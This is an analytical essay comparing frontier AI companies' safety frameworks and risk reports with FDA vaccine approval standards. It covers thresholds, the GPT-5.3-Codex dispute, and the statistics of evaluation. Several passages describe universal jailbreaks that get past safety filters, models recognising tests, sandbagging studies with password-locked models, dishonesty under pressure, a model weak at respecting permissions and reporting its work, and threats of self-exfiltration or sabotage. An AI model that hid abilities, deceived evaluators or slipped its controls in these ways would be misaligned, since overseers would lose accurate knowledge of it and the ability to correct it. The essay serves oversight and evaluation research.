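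Companies have a sensible reason to count expectations. Zinner points out that by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished, so a company that waited for the benchmark would react too late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if the company publishes it, and Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts. The FDA, by contrast, asked Pfizer and Moderna for cases that had already happened.

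Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to start ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development work, use AI to search those logs for problems, and systematically examine its models for harmful tendencies. It must also publish its findings and submit them to at least one independent reviewer. OpenAI's rule for its Critical threshold is stricter on paper. It requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate for such a model.

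### xAI's numerical limits

Until mid-2026, xAI intended to check two numerical limits before releasing a model. Under the December version of its framework (xAI, 2025), the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

xAI wrote the biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Some were harmless, while others were restricted because they concerned steps toward a weapon, such as acquiring a dangerous pathogen or evading export controls. The score shows how often the model answers a question it should refuse. It doesn't measure how much the model knows, and a model with expert knowledge of weapons would pass if its filters worked. The limit was therefore a sufficiency criterion for safeguards, which is the piece missing from the other companies' frameworks.

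xAI's 5% limit on how often its model could answer restricted questions was incomplete, because xAI didn't give the number of questions or say whether testers would try to get around the filters. If the model answered 4 out of 100 restricted questions, it would pass, but the 95% confidence interval for its true answer rate would extend to about 10%, twice the limit. The FDA's lower-bound rule guarded against results like this.

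Attackers can also try more than once, so a 5% failure rate is less reassuring than it sounds. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker who tried 14 wordings would have about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and a single answer is rarely enough to make a weapon.

The other test, MASK, compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when someone pressures it to lie. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* describes situations where honesty matters, such as professional communication and reporting statistics, and makes 1,000 of them public. xAI used the test because a model that deceives people may be harder to control. Under a limit of one half, a model could lie in 49 of 100 situations and still pass.

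*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes an earlier version of the framework that had the same limits. It calls them "near-meaningless" and argues that meeting them is little evidence of safety. This seems fair for the honesty limit, but it is too harsh for the refusal limit. Refusing 19 of 20 dangerous questions is clearly better than answering them all, and outsiders could at least ask whether xAI had met that limit.

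xAI also named several tests of dangerous knowledge, including one on practical virology and another in which a model looks for the mistake in a laboratory procedure. It set no limits for these, but it planned to add more thresholds. It went the other way. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 contains no numerical limits and names no benchmarks. The company now decides whether a risk is acceptable through "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

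The new version is more thorough in other ways. It covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control, and in it xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. But xAI is now much more like the other developers, in that it lists dangers and promises to use its judgment.

### What companies promise if a model crosses a threshold

The first frameworks contained firmer promises. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, paired each level of capability with a set of safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI's draft framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Google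 DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024.

The idea spread the same month at the summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds, so the commitments didn't set a common standard.

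Anthropic's promise has since weakened. Under the May 2025 version, the company no longer had to pause automatically if a model needed stronger safeguards before they were ready. It promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment too. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires a delay only in certain situations that depend on Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its progress on them, but it calls the goals "not hard commitments".

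Not every company has gone as far. OpenAI still has its rule to halt development at the Critical level. Under its 2025 framework, Meta stops developing a model at the "critical" level, keeps it unreleased at "high", and may release it at "moderate". These rules are clear, but they take effect only when the company itself decides that a model has reached the level, so if the threshold is vague, the rule may bind the company less than it appears to.

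Anthropic can still stop when it wants to, and its policy has said so explicitly since April 2026. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This is a substantial step for a company that earns its money from releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defends slowing down but still considers a pause in AI development itself "both infeasible and undesirable".

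A voluntary pause shows outsiders that a company is willing to give something up, but not what evidence would end the pause or start another. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also preparing a policy on how fast AI research should proceed.

### Why developers prefer flexible thresholds

Anthropic has explained its reasons in the most detail, partly because it tried stricter rules first. Its 2023 policy called for tests every three months and a safety margin large enough that a model's effective computing power could grow sixfold without the model reaching a dangerous level. When the company reviewed the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one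 area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track its compliance. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to as much as six months, arguing that the old schedule had led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It also dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

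The same revision ended the use of pre-specified tests. Anthropic gave three reasons: a test chosen in advance might miss a new danger, it might be stricter than the real danger required, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The company now has to use the best evidence available at the time to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. It later stopped specifying lists of safeguards for future models for similar reasons, having found the lists "overly rigid".

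xAI raises two further difficulties. People use general-purpose models in so many ways that a developer can't anticipate them all. A model may also recognize that someone is testing it and behave differently, in which case a good score could mean very little. Vaccine trials have neither problem, because a vaccine has one main purpose and can't tell whether it is in a trial.

These are good reasons not to fix one test for several years, but weaker reasons to have no pass mark when a particular model goes into testing. The FDA eventually dropped its 50% figure, but not while the first trials were running. Similarly, a developer could choose its tests for each new model and write down what result would change its decision before running them. OpenAI's internal indicators suggest that this is practical, at least for automated tests.

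Publishing the questions in a biological weapons test might help an attacker, but a company can publish a pass mark without the questions, as xAI did.

The case for revising the documents is stronger. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and some of the changes fixed real ambiguities. The company publishes each version on or before the day it takes effect and keeps a log of the changes, but readers can't tell whether it would have made the same changes if its latest model had been further from the threshold.

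## What has gone wrong where the developer is also the judge?

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks with little supervision. In the safety report that came with the release, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI narrowed its reading of a safety rule that seemed to cover the model. OpenAI did not need anyone else to accept this reading before it released the model.

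### A rule reinterpreted at release

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High. OpenAI had no proof that the model was this capable, but could not rule it out because the model had reached the scores OpenAI set on all three of its hacking benchmarks.

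The rating called for safeguards, and OpenAI added several against hackers, including monitoring and identity checks. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A misaligned model that is good at hacking might copy itself to computers outside the company or sabotage the company's research. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but it checked activity only after it had happened, and it acknowledged that this would not count as adequate protection.

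OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. The framework could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but it also had no robust test or threshold for it and relied on substitutes.

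The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company said that substitute tests and its internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had read the documents, replied that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

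OpenAI's narrower rule is reasonable in itself, since a model that hacks well but soon loses track of its plan probably couldn't escape. But OpenAI announced the rule when it needed it, and the evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote in the same system card that the hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work. But *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that the model completed none of the long, multi-stage attacks in one set of tests. Without a threshold for autonomy, nobody could say which finding should have decided the matter.

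A numerical limit doesn't prevent this kind of dispute if the developer decides which models it covers. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, reports that xAI published a 50% limit on dishonesty, measured by the MASK test, in August 2025. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% and passed.

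Google faced a similar dispute over whether a product was new enough to need testing. It promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the new version, then said it had also run additional ones. The FDA's vaccine terms left less room for such arguments because no maker could exempt its own product.

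Making the frameworks legally binding may also encourage companies to promise less. Just before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Amodei has defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility.

### A threshold without a test

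OpenAI's rule for AI that improves AI has the opposite problem. It clearly requires development to halt when a model reaches the Critical level, but it is hard to tell when a model has reached it. One criterion is a "superhuman" research agent, for which the framework includes no test. The alternative is producing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024, and that pace must last "several months".

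Critics object that OpenAI doesn't define a generation or say how many months "several" means, and that the halt could come too late. If "several" means six, a company moving at five times the 2024 pace would make 30 months of progress by 2024 standards before it had to stop, and more if the pace were still rising.

The pace is also hard to measure. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that better training methods take between 4.5 and 14.3 months to halve the computing power needed for a given result. That range spans a factor of about three, even though this is one of the better-measured parts of AI progress. A developer could honestly be unsure whether progress had sped up fivefold or only twofold.

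The lower level, High, which takes a mid-career engineer as its yardstick, is easier to recognize, but OpenAI still has to use its judgment. To decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached it, OpenAI used two tests:

- **Code changes.** The model tried to reproduce changes that engineers had made to a large internal codebase.
- **Diagnosis.** The model tried to explain 20 real problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day.

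The new model did about as well as its predecessor on the code changes and slightly worse on the diagnoses. OpenAI concluded that it could rule out the High level. That is probably right, given the lack of improvement, but the company did not say what score would have led it to a different conclusion. Twenty problems is also a very small sample. If a model solved 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 27% to 73%. Outside organizations tested GPT-5.3-Codex for hacking and deception, but OpenAI lists none for self-improvement.

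OpenAI publishes some reference scores. For a test in which models find mistakes in laboratory procedures, its "indicative threshold" is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Critics have proposed a firmer threshold for self-improvement, under which development would halt once an independent body found that a model could complete, half the time, tasks that take skilled people two months. Two months is somewhat arbitrary, as the FDA's 50% was, but people could at least check whether a model had reached it.

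### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks judged risk partly by what other developers had released. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though Microsoft and Amazon only implied that they did this.

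OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards, judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic's clause grew broader. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protections, reasoning that it would add little to the risk. Anthropic replaced that wording in 2026, although its policy still makes some delays depend on competitors. In September 2025, Google DeepMind dropped a line that made its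 protections depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it kept the option of weaker security when comparable public models have weak security.

There is a real argument for these clauses. If anyone can get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company's filters will stop only the attackers who don't go to the first, and filters cost money and annoy legitimate users. But Williams and colleagues point out that the argument works for misuse only under three conditions:

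- attackers know about the less protected model;
- they can switch to it easily;
- they gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the last condition unlikely, because one model may be strong where another is weak. The argument is even less convincing for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people using unsafe models. It is weakest for loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double the chance for a single model.

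A company also has to judge a rival's abilities and safeguards from the outside, which is difficult because developers struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

Even accurate judgments could add up to a large increase in risk. If ten decisions in a row each raised the total risk by 5%, the risk would end up 63% higher, because 1.05¹⁰ is 1.63. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this increase but doesn't stop it, since the rival can relax its safeguards again. This resembles bio-creep in vaccines, except that the FDA chose the allowed margin itself.

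Williams and colleagues give no example of a company using its clause, so the harm is still hypothetical. A company might also hesitate to use it because, after removing a safeguard it had once adopted, it would have trouble arguing in court that the danger was unforeseeable.

### Ratings that are hard to compare

A High rating from one company means little to another that uses different thresholds and tests. Ratings can be hard to compare even within one company. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking but not its two predecessors, while Irregular found the three models "materially similar". The table shows why the two companies could disagree, using results OpenAI published for both sets of tests.

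| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: attacks on simulated networks** | 7 of 11 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| **Irregular: attacks on simulated networks** | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| **Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws** | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| **Irregular: evading detection** | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| **OpenAI's rating** | Below High | Below High | High |

On simulated networks, the two testers rank GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex in opposite orders. Both could be right, because differences in the tasks and in the software around the models may explain the disagreement. OpenAI's published summary also overstates the gap between the models in its own tests. It gives pass rates of 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but the 47% is 7 of 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2 Thinking has no result for four of them. On the 11 scenarios with results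 for both models, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 (91%) and GPT-5.2 Thinking passed 7 (64%), a gap of 27 percentage points rather than 33.

Scoring rules matter just as much. OpenAI gave the model 16 tries at each scenario and counted a pass if it succeeded at least once. A model with a 10% chance of success per try would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A company that allowed only one try would report 10% for the same model on the same task. OpenAI's rule is sensible for hacking, since an attacker can try again, but a reader comparing two companies' percentages needs to know which rule each used.

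Vaccine makers also measured things differently, but the five trials in the American network shared definitions of disease and a statistical plan. AI has no equivalent yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes standards for outside assessments as "nascent". Developers usually negotiate separate contracts for assessments that involve confidential information, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

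An outside assessor can at least ask several companies the same question. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside a company might operate outside its control. The four companies' participation suggests that trade secrets don't make common assessments impossible.

### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

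METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and it has repeatedly agreed with their conclusions while rejecting the arguments for them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

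Anthropic's next report covered models up to July 2026 and raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters, which it had not noticed at the time, and retrospectively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The company deserves credit for disclosing this, but its earlier rating relied on a faulty safeguard.

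Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe misalignment of a pervasive, undetected kind is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims use weaker words, such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Whether they justify "very unlikely" depends on whether they are independent. Four independent pieces of evidence that each halve the odds that a model is misaligned would together cut the odds to a sixteenth, but if all four would miss the same kind of misaligned model, they may do little more than halve the odds. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

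Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, agreed that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low becomes weaker with each more capable generation of models.

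METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing from the company. The arrangement worked in this case, but it depended on Anthropic choosing not to use those powers.

Anthropic gave METR much more access that autumn for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning.

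In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold is meant to give warning before the risk is large, so a low risk doesn't excuse failing to notice when a model crosses it.

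OpenAI's case for its hacking safeguards also raises the question of how much evidence is enough. The company asked testers to find universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get around its filter across many requests. They found six complete ones in 1,375 hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute built another in about 10 hours. That jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries per request.

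OpenAI concluded that the safeguards still "sufficiently minimized" the risk despite six universal jailbreaks. It said that the filter was only one layer, that it could detect and ban people who got past it, and that it would fix the weaknesses. Those are good points, and the tests didn't cover the whole system. But it would be useful to know how many jailbreaks would have delayed the release, since six did not.

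### What researchers lose without a target

Without a stated target, researchers can't work out how large a study needs to be. Take the novice weapons study that the Frontier Model Forum describes, with half the participants using an AI model. Suppose that 20% succeed without the model. For a conventional study with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

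n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it.

| Smallest increase that matters | Success rate with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 40% | About 80 |
| 10 percentage points | 30% | About 290 |
| 5 percentage points | 25% | About 1,090 |

A developer that hasn't decided how large an increase would be dangerous can't choose between these rows. It will probably run the study it can afford, and a study with 80 people per group is much cheaper than one with 1,090. If the smaller study finds no significant difference, that may satisfy someone who worries only about a 20-point increase, but it is very little evidence against a 5-point increase.

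METR recommended a bigger sample for Anthropic's staff survey, but how much bigger depends on how large a speedup Anthropic wants to detect. CureVac, by contrast, could plan for 160 cases because it knew its target.

With a target, researchers also know when to stop. Without one, even honest researchers may fall into optional stopping, because people naturally look harder for errors in results they don't like.

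### Two models held back

Developers do sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic did when it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview. When Nathan Calvin criticized the company's safety record in October 2026, Amodei listed the delay among choices that had cost Anthropic money, along with its support for Senate Bill 53 and its strict biological filters. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the exchange, agrees that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

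OpenAI also held back its newest model after testing because of doubts about whether it would follow instructions and respect limits on its permissions, according to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The article cites a *Business Insider* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at sustained, difficult work but still fell short in handling permissions and reporting what it had done.

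Both decisions count against the view that a company will always release a model if allowed. But there is little sign that either was based on a threshold set in advance. Amodei presents the Mythos delay as a sacrifice that shows Anthropic's good faith, which would be an odd way to describe following a rule. Jain's reported reasons concern the model's behavior, and the report mentions no score that the model failed to reach. OpenAI may have had such a score internally, but outsiders cannot predict what would lead it to hold back the next model.

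GPT-5.3-Codex is the better example of a developer setting a threshold for itself and acting when a model reaches it. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of OpenAI's three hacking benchmarks. When this one passed all three, OpenAI treated it as High and added safeguards against misuse, even though it was not sure the model deserved the rating. Irregular calls the rating a "conservative deployment posture". In the same release, though, OpenAI decided that the misalignment safeguards were not required, without a fixed test score on which to base that decision.

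### Self-judging or poor measurement?

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an outside judge using the same tests could have applied the rule as written or made OpenAI amend it before the release, though it could not have measured long-range autonomy any better than OpenAI did. xAI would have had to persuade such a judge that its honesty limit didn't cover a coding model. These problems in applying the rules come mainly from developers judging themselves.

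The clauses about rivals exist because each developer sets its own rules. A company would have less reason to match a competitor's weak safeguards if both had to meet the same minimum. Ratings aren't comparable for a similar reason, although even a common judge would have to decide which of several imperfect hacking tests to trust.

The self-improvement threshold is hard to apply partly because nobody can yet measure the pace of AI progress precisely, and an outside judge would have the same trouble. But OpenAI could say how many months it means by "several" without better science.

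Poor measurement explains most of the weakness in Anthropic's risk reports. Models have outgrown the company's best task-based tests of automated research, according to ai.rud.is. METR had deep access, but it writes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Unlike METR, an outside judge could still have refused permission until the evidence improved.

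The two causes also make each other worse, because pressure has more influence when the evidence supports several readings. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

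## Can a danger be ruled out the way a benefit is shown?

The FDA asked vaccine makers to show a benefit, which a trial could do with about 150 cases of COVID-19. AI developers have to show that a harm won't happen, and often the harm is unprecedented. If no test can show this, it is hardly fair to blame developers for lacking a numerical threshold.

This is the best objection to comparing drug approval with AI safety, and much of it is right. A vaccine trial has an agreed endpoint (the outcome that counts), random assignment, many independent cases, and a fixed product that doesn't react to the test. AI evaluation has at best a partial substitute for each.

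### Endpoints and comparison groups

A vaccine trial counts cases of the illness that the vaccine should prevent. AI developers can't stage a biological attack to see whether a model helps, so they use substitutes such as virology questions, hacking exercises and harmless versions of laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that benchmarks are often only indirectly related to real-world risks, and that experts have no agreed method for turning even a realistic simulation into an estimate of risk. A study that gives novices a laboratory, materials and a clear goal can overstate the risk, because it removes obstacles that real attackers face. Tests may also miss a danger, since a model that fails at one step of making a weapon may still help with a step that nobody tested.

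Some AI failures, such as harmful answers, are easier to observe, but people still have to agree on what counts as harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter grader will find a higher rate of harm in the same model. Vaccine makers had this problem too, so the FDA recommended a standard definition of a case of the disease. AI testers could adopt a standard definition of a harmful answer.

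Studies of how much a model helps novices can use random assignment, but they take so many resources that the Forum doubts developers can run one for every model. Tests of whether a model might act against its developers have no participants to assign to groups. The nearest equivalent is a positive control, in which testers run the same test on a model known to have the dangerous ability and see how often it is detected. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report the results.

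### Independent cases

In a vaccine trial, one participant's infection usually reveals little about another's. AI testers often write their prompts from a small number of templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse its close variants. If each template produces m prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

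independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of just 0.1, a test with 1,000 prompts is worth about 290. An expert who tries a hundred prompts in a row, adjusting each to the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred.

Readers often can't make this correction because developers leave out the counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares selected results from several developers and finds that the developers count different things. An OpenAI result covered repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, each tried 30 times. Sometimes a developer reports 0% without saying how many trials it ran. Zero failures in 20 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%, and zero in 2,000 with a rate of only 0.15%. Developers could fix this by publishing the counts.

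### A product that changes with its tools

Vaccine makers had to show that each factory could produce consistent batches. An AI model's abilities are less stable because they depend on elicitation, the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring them out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

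That model is now old, and Barnett and Thiergart thought later ones might need less help. But the general problem is well documented. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on some tasks, better elicitation made much more difference than a newer model version. The Forum adds that people keep finding better techniques after a release, so a model that fails a test with today's tools might pass it with next year's. It suggests leaving a safety margin or treating results as valid for a limited time.

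### A subject that may recognize the test

Vaccine trials are blinded because people may behave differently if they know what they have received. It is harder to keep an AI model from noticing that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

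Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions were often an obvious clue. To avoid such clues, the researchers took real conversations, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. GPT-5.2 labeled the resulting conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones, which makes the method a fairly good substitute for blinding.

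Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. It is therefore uncertain how much this recognition distorts test results.

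A more serious possibility is sandbagging, where a model hides an ability during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, examined whether testers would notice. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and only two after it was allowed to train the models.

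Recovering the hidden ability was easier than detecting that it was hidden. Training on a single correct answer from the same test restored the full performance of both models, but better prompts did not do so reliably. This is encouraging, though a model that hides an ability for its own reasons might be harder to unlock than one with a password. The method also requires a correct answer, and as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can train a model to reveal a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

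### At least, but not at most

A model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails may also have the ability, because it may have had poor prompts, the wrong tools or a reason to hold back. A capability evaluation therefore shows only the least that a model can do.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument. A capable model can produce the same answers as a less capable one, so tests of behavior set no upper limit on its capability "unless the examinee cooperates". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concluded that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability.

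How much of a model's ability testers need to bring out depends on the danger. For misuse, they only have to get more out of the model than attackers can. They have some advantages, because they can test a version that rarely refuses or train it for the dangerous task, but they lose these advantages if attackers can download or steal the model. For a model acting on its own, testers would have to bring out every ability the model could use, and they have no way to know when they have done so. This is a particular problem for Anthropic's latest risk report, because METR accepted its conclusion mainly because it judged the models not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

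### The rule of three

Where testers can count failures, they can set an upper limit even if they find none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the results don't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use the rule, as regulators require, for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

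| Trials with no failures | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 520 | 1 in 174 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The FDA's usual minimum of 3,000 vaccinated people could miss a side effect that affects 1 person in 1,000. An AI developer would need 300,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

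For a large developer, running enough trials is easier than meeting the requirements *R-BED* (2026) sets for them. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million real conversations, and having a model answer 300,000 prompts is much easier than recruiting 300,000 volunteers. But the trials must be independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system. If a test leaves out the requests that cause harm, even a very large number of clean results doesn't establish an upper limit on harm in real use. Attackers also search for weaknesses, so they will find failures much more often than a random sample of users would.

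Even a very low failure rate may be too high. A model that fails in 1 of every 100,000 conversations would fail 10,000 times in a billion. That may be acceptable if the failure is a false claim to have searched the web, but not if it is giving instructions that would let someone start a pandemic.

Kaur shows that a better test can make up for fewer trials. Suppose that a team of experts can draw out harmful behavior from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to draw it out of a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much, if dangerous models had a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and acceptable ones a rate of 1 in 2,000. But the 90% figure has to come from a positive control. If the new model hides its abilities better than the reference model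 did, the experts' failure is weaker evidence of safety than the calculation suggests.

When a study finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them and how many patients they followed, and for how long. AI developers can often answer the question about numbers well, but they have more trouble showing that they looked thoroughly.

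### Vaccines had rare harms too

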